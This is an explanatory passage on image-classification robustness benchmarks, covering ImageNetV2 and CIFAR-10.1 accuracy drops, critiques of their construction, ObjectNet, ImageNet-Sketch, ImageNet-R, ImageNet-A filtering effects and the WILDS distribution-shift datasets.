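Recht and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy between two test sets into three parts: the adaptivity gap, caused by adaptive overfitting to the old set; the distribution gap, caused by the shift between the sets; and the generalization gap, caused by sampling error in the new set.

With 10,000 images, the sampling error in a model's accuracy is at most one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, and at most two at 99.99%.

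The other two gaps cannot be separated for a single model, because nobody has unused images from the original collection to test it on, but comparing many models can help. Researchers chose later models after more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so later models should have larger adaptivity gaps. If their progress came only from fitting those images, accuracy on the new set would level off while accuracy on the old set kept rising. If the new images were harder instead, all models would score lower on them, but later models would still improve on earlier ones.

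### Lower scores in the same order

Recht and colleagues tested 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and more than 60 on ImageNetV2, including some methods older than deep networks. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a selection of these models.

| Dataset | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
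| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports accuracy drops of 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's top-five accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the ImageNet contest winners five years earlier. The ranking of models hardly changed, however, and no CIFAR-10 model moved by more than four places.

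The accuracies lie close to a straight line on each dataset. In percent, the fits are

CIFAR-10: acc_new = 1.69 × acc_old − 72.7

ImageNet: acc_new = 1.11 × acc_old − 20.2

According to the first line, a model that improves from 90% to 95% on the old CIFAR-10 test set improves from about 79% to about 88% on the new one. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet. (The line is straighter still on the probit scale, and Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model of image difficulty that would produce it.)

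Slopes above 1 mean that each point gained on the old test set brought more than a point on the new one, whereas overfitting would have produced slopes below 1. Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why years of reuse did so little harm. Researchers may in effect use the test set sparingly, as some competition rules require, or the networks they train may be so similar that selecting among them cannot exploit chance features of the test set. The experiments do not favour either reason.

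The slopes cannot rule out overfitting that inflated all scores by the same amount, because this would shift the line down without changing its slope. A slope above 1 also does not make the best models more robust by every measure. The top CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly triples, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's roughly doubles, from 16.7% to 32.1%.

Several simpler explanations do not account for the drop in accuracy. About 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test images have near-copies in the training set, but this explains less than one percentage point of the drop. Retuning a VGG network for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%, and adding half of the new images to its training data also made almost no difference. When Recht and colleagues tested models on held-out training images instead of the original test images, accuracy barely changed on either dataset,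 so the original test images are not unusually easy compared with others from the same source.

The best network trained to tell old CIFAR-10 images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. One of the networks trained for this was a ResNet-110, the same design that loses 8.3 points of accuracy on the new images. With only 3,200 training images this is a weak test, but it suggests that the two sets do not differ in any obvious visual style.

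### The three versions of ImageNetV2

To find out how much the choice of images matters, Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same Flickr candidates. MatchedFrequency is the version described above, and "ImageNetV2" without further detail usually refers to it. Threshold0.7 contains ten images per class chosen from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. TopImages contains the ten images per class that workers selected most often.

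| Test set | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in top-five accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – | – |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

All three ImageNetV2 test sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and its equivalents. This difference exposes the models' sensitivity to small changes in how people select images. Recht and colleagues calculated that they could have built an even harder set from images that more than half of the workers had selected. They could not say why images that fewer workers selected are harder, but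 they list small objects, photo filters and unusual poses as possible reasons.

Models lose 11.8 points on MatchedFrequency, even though its average selection frequency is slightly higher than the original validation set's, which should make it slightly easier. They return to their original accuracy only when the average frequency is somewhere between 0.85 and 0.93.

### A bias in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attribute most of this puzzle to measurement noise. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. Recht and colleagues estimated this frequency from only about ten workers per image, then matched old and new images on that rough estimate.

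Suppose there are only two sorts of image: clear ones, which 90% of workers would select, and unclear ones, which 60% would select. Suppose also that 800 of 1,000 original ImageNet images are clear, but only 300 of 1,000 Flickr candidates are, because nobody has filtered the candidates yet. If ten workers judge each image, the probability that exactly eight select it is 19.4% for a clear image and 12.1% for an unclear one.

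| | Clear images with 8 votes | Unclear images with 8 votes | Average true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet images | 155 | 24 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 Flickr candidates | 58 | 85 | 0.72 |

Every image counted in the table has a measured frequency of 0.8. But most of the Flickr images are unclear ones that happened to get more votes than usual, while most of the ImageNet images are clear ones that happened to get fewer. Matching the two groups on measured frequency therefore produces a new test set that is harder than the old one. The measured frequencies don't show this difference because they are the same in both groups.

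More workers per image reduce the bias but never quite remove it. Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a simplified case in which the true frequencies of Flickr images follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. With n workers, the frequencies in the new test set are a mixture:

n / (n + α + β) × (ImageNet's distribution) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × (Flickr's distribution)

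If α and β are both 2 and ten workers judge each image, 29% of the mixture still follows the unfiltered Flickr distribution.

To measure the real bias, Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgments from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original ImageNet images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new set, which had appeared to be two points higher in the first experiment, was now 4.5 points lower. Both averages were higher than in the first experiment, probably because the workers were better paid and needed a good record on earlier tasks. This should not favour either dataset, since the workers did not know which one an image came from. The bias also appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the workers per image, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as their account predicts.

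They then estimated how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. Without correction, the gap is 11.7 ± 1.0 points. Reweighting the images by their 40-worker frequencies reduces it to 5.7 points, but these frequencies are still noisy, so some bias remains. The jackknife, a standard statistical correction, gives a gap of 4.6 points. Their preferred method, which models the noise directly, gives 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

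About 70% of the drop therefore comes from a difference in selection frequency that Recht and colleagues thought they had removed. Even the remaining 3.6 points may be an overestimate. The method ignores that some workers accept images more readily than others. ImageNet's images also had to satisfy both the original workers and the later ones, while ImageNetV2's had to satisfy only the later ones.

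The correction also weakens the original case against overfitting, because it lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. There is still no clear sign that progress on ImageNet fails to carry over to new images, but later models no longer appear to gain more on the new set than on the old, and some of the remaining gap could be overfitting. But the critique supports the claim that models are sensitive to how people select images, since a difference of less than five points in selection frequency goes with a difference of about eight points in accuracy. The critique does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, because nobody matched its images on selection frequency.

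### How people do on the same images

Recht and colleagues checked whether people also find CIFAR-10.1 harder than CIFAR-10 by asking nine graduate students to label the roughly 5% of images in each test set that the most models had misclassified. On average, the students were 0.8 percentage points more accurate on the new images than on the original ones. The test included only 115 images from CIFAR-10.1.

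People find ImageNet much harder than CIFAR-10, because few can name all 1,000 of its classes, which include 118 breeds of dog. The usual human baseline comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Two expert annotators, who could give up to five answers per image, had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%. Later claims that networks had surpassed people on ImageNet mostly relied on the 5.1% figure, which comes from one person labelling 1,500 images.

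Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people much more thoroughly. The five, all co-authors, practised on validation images that were not in the test, wrote a labelling guide and consulted a dog expert. They then labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2 in random order, with 100 training images per class for reference. Any valid label for an image counted as correct. AdvProp and FixRes in the table were among the best models of the time, and FixRes had been pretrained on about a billion Instagram photographs.

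| | All classes: ImageNet | All classes: ImageNetV2 | Objects only: ImageNet | Objects only: ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
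| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Each person's overall scores on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 are within a point of each other, while all the models lost between 5 and 8 points. Three of the people had seen the test images while checking labels more than six months earlier. D and E had not, and their results follow the same pattern. People made most of their mistakes on animals. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person was 4 points ahead of the best model on ImageNet and nearly 11 points ahead on ImageNetV2.

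The drop also remains on images that people find easy. On images that the five people typically labelled within a minute, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 79.6% and FixRes's from 96.2% to 92.3%, while no person's accuracy fell by more than one percentage point.

These results may be compatible with the finding that crowd workers select ImageNetV2's images less often, because the two tasks differ. A crowd worker glances at a grid of 48 pictures and decides whether each fits a given label, whereas the trained labellers spent a median of 26 seconds per image and had examples for comparison. Selection frequency may therefore measure how obvious a label is at a glance, and an image can be less obvious without being ambiguous to someone who looks carefully. On this reading, the difference in selection frequency explains where the drop comes from, but the drop is still a failure of the models.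 The study used only five labellers, all among its authors, and 1,000 images per test set, which is a small basis for a general claim about people. It also does not show whether untrained people would be equally consistent across the test sets.

### Images with more than one right answer

Ordinary accuracy scoring counts only one label per image as correct, but many ImageNet pictures have several correct labels. A photograph labelled "desk" may also show a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all ImageNet classes. One picture is officially labelled "picket fence", although a wedding party stands in front of the fence. Some classes overlap by definition, so an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker".

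Shankar and colleagues reviewed every label that any of 72 models had predicted for about 40,000 images. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet validation images they checked had more than one correct label. Models scored a median of 8.9 points higher when any correct label counted. Other images have the wrong label. Shankar and colleagues cite bird experts' estimate that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird images are mislabeled.

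A rebuilt test set cannot expose every effect of such labels, because its builders deliberately repeat the original labelling procedure. A model that has learned to name the fence and ignore the wedding party may be marked correct on both sets. Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, tested for this by relabelling the original validation images. They kept the original label wherever all their models agreed with it and sent the other 24,889 images to human raters. Five raters judged each image, deciding separately whether each of up to eight candidate labels applied. Recent classifiers' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones. Some of the progress on ImageNet seems to have come from learning how its images were labelled, and a slope near 1 on ImageNetV2 does not rule that out.

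For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), expert reviewers sorted all the remaining mistakes of leading models by type and severity. According to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), nearly half of these mistakes were valid labels that the annotations had missed.

Anzaku and colleagues argue that images with several valid labels are also a main cause of the drop on ImageNetV2. They evaluated 315 models trained on ImageNet. For an image with k valid labels, they compared the model's k highest-ranked classes, instead of only the first, with all k labels. With this scoring, the gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 was substantially smaller.

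Extra labels are unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy. Anzaku and colleagues quote Shankar and colleagues' estimates, from samples of 1,000 images each, that 30.0% of ImageNet images and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images have several valid labels. If those estimates are right, then even if models failed on every such image and were right on all the others, the higher share alone would lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points. For extra labels to explain a larger drop, the images with several labels would also have to be more confusing in ImageNetV2 than in ImageNet. And Shankar and colleagues' models lost 5 to 8 points even though any valid label counted as correct. Comparing this with the usual drop of 11 to 14 points gives only a rough guide to the effect of extra labels, because it is unclear which version of ImageNetV2 their 1,000 test images came from. Adding this effect to Engstrom and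 colleagues' correction could also count part of the drop twice, since an image whose labelled object is in the background may have both a low selection frequency and several valid labels.

The new labels depend on annotators' judgment. For *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), pairs of annotators relabelled all 10,000 ImageNetV2 images, starting from a strong model's suggestions. The pairs disagreed enough on 6,425 images that the researchers sent those images to more experienced annotators.

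Newer networks still showed the drop in ordinary accuracy. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, compared 38 networks on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, using only ten object categories. Some had trained on hundreds of millions or even billions of images. On average, the 38 networks scored 10.4 points lower on ImageNetV2.

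## Unusual viewpoints, drawings and hard photographs: ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A

ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A differ from ImageNet on purpose, unlike ImageNetV2, which was designed to change as little as possible. ObjectNet varies the objects' poses and surroundings, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R use different kinds of picture, and ImageNet-A uses harder photographs.

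### Household objects in odd positions

Chairs in online photographs are usually upright, seen from a familiar angle, and in a room where chairs belong. A network trained on such pictures can learn to rely on the room or the pose as well as the chair. To separate objects from their usual settings and poses, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to take new photographs to their specifications for *ObjectNet*.

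Mechanical Turk workers took ObjectNet's photographs, using their phones and their own belongings. An app named an object in a few words, without showing an example that might influence the worker's choice. It then assigned a randomly chosen room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). The phone showed a box with labelled faces, and the worker turned the object to match it. Workers could match the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees.

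Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 images for ObjectNet from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. Many of the rejected images were photographs of screens, taken by workers who did not have the object. The final set has 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. It covers only indoor objects that a person can safely pick up and turn, so it has no animals, and no vehicles larger than a bicycle. There is no training set, and the licence forbids using the images to update any model's weights. Each image has a red border one pixel wide, which makes copies easier to find in other datasets. Testers remove the border before use.

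The six networks tested, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018), scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet images of the same 113 classes. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap showed no sign of narrowing. Seven people who listed the objects in each scene were correct about 95% of the time.

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the three things they varied. For each class, they ranked the rooms, rotations and camera angles by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the ranked accuracies over all classes. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. However, ranking within each class first makes chance variation look like an effect. An average class has about 41 images per room. If a network were right 29% of the time in every room, which is ResNet-152's overall accuracy, the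 best and worst of four rooms would still differ by nearly 15 points on average. (Chance differences are smaller for classes that the network nearly always gets right or wrong.) This breakdown is therefore weak evidence about how much each factor contributes, though the overall drop is not in doubt.

They also made one exception to their licence and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet images. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 images for each shared class, and reached only 50% with 64. They take this as evidence that the difficulty is not a quirk of the photographs that a network could learn from a few examples. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show how much fine-tuning the whole network would have helped.

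### Borji's objection

ObjectNet's photographs show real rooms with many things in them. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that Barbu and colleagues had taken networks trained mostly on close-ups of single objects and tested them on a different task, naming one object in a cluttered scene. If the labelled object is a teapot, a network that names the table under it is marked wrong. Barbu and colleagues, however, describe the objects as centred and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered. Borji acknowledges in the preprint that he had not measured the clutter.

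To test the objection, he drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole images, and 20 to 30 points higher than he measured for whole images with his own code. Their code was not yet available, but he suggests that they may have scored higher than he did on whole images by averaging predictions over several altered copies of each image. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 27% on whole images to 70% on boxes.

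Taking 10 to 15 points off the original drop leaves a gap of roughly 25 to 35 points. Borji estimates that at least 15 points remain, but he assumes that cropping would add as much as 30 points to the best published scores, a gain nobody measured. His comparison also favors the networks because he cropped the ObjectNet images but not the ImageNet ones. He agreed with Barbu and colleagues that ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), an expanded version of the preprint, reaches the same conclusion.

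Borji also found faulty and doubtful labels while drawing the boxes. His examples include a pillow, a skirt and a tray with the wrong label, objects mostly hidden by the hand holding them, and a pet food container that a person could identify only by reading it. Some classes are easy to confuse, such as bath towels and bed sheets. His correction dealt with clutter, although Taori and colleagues treat the corrected scores as allowing for these label problems. He did not count the wrong labels or rescore the networks without them. The 95% human accuracy suggests that wrong labels cannot explain a 25-point gap, although people had an easier task because they were allowed to list everything they saw, while a network gets one guess.

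### Rotation on its own

Computer graphics can isolate the effect of pose better than photographs can. Abbas and Deny rendered 17 detailed 3D objects, including a tank, a forklift and a park bench, and turned each one while keeping everything else the same. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised over 90% of the time when upright. The 38 networks they tested lost an average of 29.5 points when the objects were in unusual poses. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which had trained on 300 million images, lost the least, at 14.5 points, but it still mistook a tank turned by 90 degrees for a shield.

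The background also affected accuracy. Weaker networks became less accurate when Abbas and Deny turned only the background, which suggests that they used it to identify the object. The best networks, however, became more accurate when the natural background was removed, perhaps because an upright street behind an overturned tank is confusing.

When Abbas and Deny changed both an object's size and its rotation, most networks' accuracy was close to the product of their accuracies on each change alone. A network that is right 80% of the time on rotated objects and 90% of the time on resized ones would be right about 72% of the time on objects with both changes. ObjectNet varies several things at once, so a network's accuracy can drop a lot even if no single change affects it severely.

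On videos that people filmed while walking around real objects, the same networks scored only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2. Four networks trained on very large datasets scored nearly the same on both. Abbas and Deny suggest that people who walk around an object do not see it from every unusual angle. ObjectNet therefore probably needed its detailed instructions to photographers to get such poses.

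### Drawings, paintings and toys

ImageNet-Sketch tests whether a classifier can recognize objects without the surface detail of a photograph. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced it as the first sketch dataset to match ImageNet's validation set in size and classes, with 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. The researchers searched for 100 images per class and deleted those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. Because of these near-duplicates, the set provides somewhat less independent evidence than 50,000 distinct images would.

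Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected a wider range of pictures for ImageNet-R, where R stands for "renditions". ImageNet's instructions to annotators were "photos only, no painting, no drawings", and ImageNet-R contains what that rule excluded: cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoos, sculptures, plush toys and scenes from video games. The researchers searched Flickr with phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", crowd workers selected the pictures that showed the right object, and graduate students checked that each had only one correct label. They chose 200 classes that have plenty of renditions and are hard to confuse, since few people could tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

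ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R remove different visual cues. A line drawing keeps an object's outline but has little colour or texture. In ImageNet-R, a painted strawberry is still red, and a plush dog has a texture, though not that of a real dog. Renditions can also change an object's shape, as when a cartoon exaggerates a feature, so an error on ImageNet-R does not always mean that a model relies on texture. The two sets are not independent, because ImageNet-R includes line drawings from an earlier collection, apparently ImageNet-Sketch.

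ResNet-50's accuracy was 92.1% on ordinary ImageNet images of the 200 classes and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, a drop of 56 points. Two training methods that discourage reliance on natural texture raised ImageNet-R accuracy: stylized training images, which Geirhos and colleagues had used to make networks rely more on shape, raised it to 41.5%, and AugMix raised it to 41.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues also introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training image through an image-processing network after randomly altering the network's weights and internal signals. DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy to 46.8%.

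These gains are evidence that robustness to artificial distortions can carry over to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues, who had reported little such transfer, analysed the same networks and agreed that DeepAugment with AugMix does better on ImageNet-R than its ordinary accuracy would predict. But the benefit depends on the kind of shift. On a separate set of Street View pictures of shops, error rates roughly doubled when Hendrycks and colleagues switched from North American shops to French ones, and no augmentation method helped much.

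The size of the drop in accuracy can be misleading. Adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's drop on ImageNet-R from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because its error on ordinary images rose from 7.9% to 25.1%. Its error on renditions also rose, from 63.9% to 68.6%.

Pretraining on the roughly 14 million labelled images in ImageNet-21K raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures did help, but Instagram has many renditions. CLIP's later large gains on renditions were also partly due to the drawings in its training data.

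### Photographs that fooled ResNet-50

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 ImageNet classes that are difficult to confuse and selected photographs as follows:

1. They downloaded photographs that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had tagged with a class name.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of every photograph and deleted it if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
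3. They limited each type of confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, to 15 images.
4. They picked clear photographs with one valid label by hand.

The ImageNet-A researchers began with 81,413 downloaded photographs of dragonflies. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, and the limit on confusions reduced these to 1,452. The researchers kept 80, about one in a thousand of the original photographs, though they could have selected hundreds more with more time. They estimate that the graduate students who worked on ImageNet-A classified about 90% of its images correctly.

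DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images in ImageNet-A, scored about 2% on them. Ordinary classifiers score at least 90% on normal images of the same classes. After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that networks often use an object's surroundings as a cue, associating snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Predictions could also change wildly between similar images. One classifier labelled successive frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

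Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, examined the role of the background more closely. They noted that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small and in cluttered or unusual places, such as stingrays lying on a shore. In a sample of 100 images, they mapped the regions that most influenced a network's answer. In about 70% of the errors, those regions did not overlap the object. They then built classifiers from object detectors, which first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region. One network's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 22.3%, and that of the much stronger EfficientNet-B7 rose from 38.1% to 45.7%. The detectors had also been trained on boxes drawn around objects in the training images, which gave them information the original classifiers lacked. The results still agree with Borji's on ObjectNet, in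 that models seem to misclassify some objects because they fail to locate them.

Finding the object was not enough, however. When they cropped the objects by hand, the classifiers still did much worse than trained people.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R reward different improvements. The table gives accuracy in percent, from the two papers that introduced the sets.

| Network | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
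|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50 with stylized training images | 41.5 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 41.1 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 37.2 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3 | 6.1 |

Training on stylized images improves accuracy on ImageNet-R but has almost no effect on ImageNet-A, while training on more labelled photographs does the reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. This suggests that no single misleading cue causes most of the errors, since fine-tuning should have helped if one did.

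### How filtering distorts comparisons

Much of the drop to a score of 2% comes from how the set was made. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate photographs and ResNet-50 classifies 900 correctly. The filter deletes those 900 and keeps the other 100. Four imaginary networks would then score as follows.

| Network | Accuracy on all 1,000 (%) | Accuracy on the remaining 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker; fails wherever ResNet-50 fails | 85 | 0 |
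| ResNet-50 | 90 | 0 |
| Better; also solves 20 of ResNet-50's failures | 92 | 20 |
| Equally accurate, but solves 30 of ResNet-50's failures and fails on 30 others | 90 | 30 |

The filter hides the five-point difference between the first two networks and increases the third network's two-point advantage to 20 points. The fourth network is less accurate overall than the third but scores higher after filtering because its errors are less similar to ResNet-50's.

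Taori and colleagues found this pattern in their 2020 collection of 204 ImageNet models. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5%, since it has 200 classes). Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each further point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the ImageNet-A scores therefore bend sharply at ResNet-50, whereas scores on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 lie close to a straight line. Taori and colleagues concluded that filtering does not necessarily produce a harder shift, because the initial drop is larger than on other test sets but later models reduce it much faster.

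Something similar happened with Swag, a filtered test of common sense in language. When the test came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

This also complicates the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that better architectures are a promising way to improve robustness. Small changes to ResNet-50's internal blocks raised accuracy on ImageNet-A to 14.6%, and DeiT-small, a vision transformer with a similar number of parameters, reached 19.0%. These designs may be more robust, or they may score higher only because they make different mistakes from the network used to select the images. ImageNet-A results alone can't distinguish between these explanations. DeiT was also trained with augmentation that is known to improve ResNets' accuracy on this set.

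ImageNet-A remains a useful record of images that earlier models misclassified. A low score would show that a newer model still has the same weaknesses. A high score shows either that it has overcome them or that it trained on similar pictures from the same websites, which Li and colleagues warn may happen with web data. Even a high score reveals little about the newer model's own weaknesses, because nobody selected the images to find them. The graduate students' 90% is also a rough ceiling, and a few points above it may reflect agreement with the annotators more than better recognition. EfficientNet-B7's 38.1% was still far below that in 2021, but that network was trained only on ImageNet, and scores are rising so steeply that such figures soon become outdated.

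Researchers who need hard images can limit the distortion by reporting results on filtered and unfiltered images separately. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested people and networks on rotated objects, half of them chosen because an EfficientNet had misclassified them. It also compared people and networks separately on the half that EfficientNet had classified correctly, where a human advantage could not come from choosing images to fool a network.

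## New hospitals, cameras, regions and users: WILDS

The image test sets described so far measure how well a model names everyday objects. Koh and colleagues instead built WILDS from data collected for practical purposes, such as finding tumours, monitoring wildlife, mapping poverty and moderating comments. They worked with specialists in each field to choose the ten datasets.

### Mixtures of domains

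Each example in WILDS has an input x, a label y and a domain d, which records where the example comes from, such as the camera that took a photograph. Each domain has its own distribution P(d). The training and test distributions are mixtures of these with different weights:

P_train = Σ q_train(d) × P(d)

P_test = Σ q_test(d) × P(d)

The sums run over all domains, and q_train(d) is the share of the training data from domain d. Suppose three hospitals supply equal numbers of training images and a fourth supplies all the test images. The training weights are then 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and the test weights are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

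The hospital example is a case of domain generalization, in which the training and test data share no domains. Models are usually scored on their average performance over the test data. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training but the proportions differ, and models are usually scored on the domain where they do worst. A model's error on a mixture of domains is the weighted average of its errors on each domain, so its error on the worst domain is the highest it can have on any mixture.

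Some WILDS datasets test both how well a model handles new domains and how evenly it performs across known groups. For example, a model trained on satellite images from before 2013 has to classify later images, which come from new domains, and do so equally well in every region of the world. The regions all appear in the training data.

No model can be robust to every possible shift, so Koh and colleagues looked for training data that varied enough for a model to learn what tends to change. The wildlife training photos, for example, come from more than 200 cameras. Training algorithms may use the domain labels, which in this dataset identify the camera that took each photo.

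### Choosing a reference score

The size of a drop depends on which in-distribution score it is measured against. In GlobalWheat, one of the ten datasets, models find wheat heads in overhead photographs of fields. The training fields are in Europe, and the test fields are in North America and Australia. An ordinary model scored 77.1% on new images from the European fields and 51.2% on the test fields, a gap of 26 points. But wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. If the test fields are harder, even a model trained on them would score below 77.1%, and the gap would overstate the effect of the shift.

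Koh and colleagues call this comparison train-to-train, because the reference score is measured on held-out data from the training distribution. To isolate the effect of the shift, researchers should score the reference model and the model under evaluation on the same test data. Ideally, the reference model would also train only on the test domains, but these rarely have enough labelled examples. As a practical compromise, the mixed-to-test setting replaces part of the training set with examples from the test domains, keeps the set's size constant, and scores the model on the remaining test examples.

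For GlobalWheat, WILDS moved half of each test session's images into training. On the other half, the model trained on this mix scored 63.3% and the ordinary model scored 49.6%. This gap of 13.7 points is about half the train-to-train gap. In one American session, where leaves hid some of the wheat heads, accuracy was 48.9% with training images from that session and 17.9% without them, so the images were hard and the shift lowered accuracy further. In a Canadian session, the two models scored 78.3% and 77.1%, so the shift did almost no harm there.

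The train-to-train setting can also make a gap look too small. In RxRx1, a dataset of cell images from repeated laboratory experiments, the test batches contain more of an easily classified cell type. An ordinary model scored 29.9% on them, which is 6.0 points below the train-to-train reference of 35.9% but 9.9 points below the mixed-to-test reference of 39.8%.

Mixed-to-test is also biased, because one model has to fit both distributions and may do worse on the test domains than a specialised model would. Train-to-train is adequate when a dataset has many domains and the test domains are chosen at random, as with the cameras in the wildlife data. When the groups of interest are too small to train on, Koh and colleagues compare the worst group's score with the average.

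That last comparison is the weakest, because some groups score below average by chance. Performance on the Amazon dataset of product reviews is measured by the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers. If a model had a true accuracy of 72% for every reviewer, and each reviewer had written 100 reviews, the 10th percentile would still be about 66%. The observed value was 53.8%, so under these assumptions chance would explain only part of the gap.

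### New cameras and rare animals

Ecologists use camera traps to photograph wild animals. iWildCam contains 203,029 of these photographs from 323 cameras. A model has to assign each photograph to one of 182 classes, including "empty", which makes up about a third of the images. The training set comes from 243 cameras and the test set from 48 others. The in-distribution test uses photographs that the training cameras took on different days.

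The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Suppose 990 of 1,000 photographs show turkeys and 10 show ocelots. A model that always answers "turkey" has an accuracy of 99%, but its F1 is about 0.99 for turkeys and 0 for ocelots, so its macro F1 is only about 0.50. Koh and colleagues chose this score because endangered species are rare and often matter most.

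A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on iWildCam had a macro F1 of 47.0 on cameras seen in training and 31.0 on new ones. Average accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, so the loss was probably concentrated in less common classes. A likely cause is that each camera has a fixed background and tends to photograph the same species. A model can learn to associate a particular clearing with turkeys, which doesn't help it identify animals at another site.

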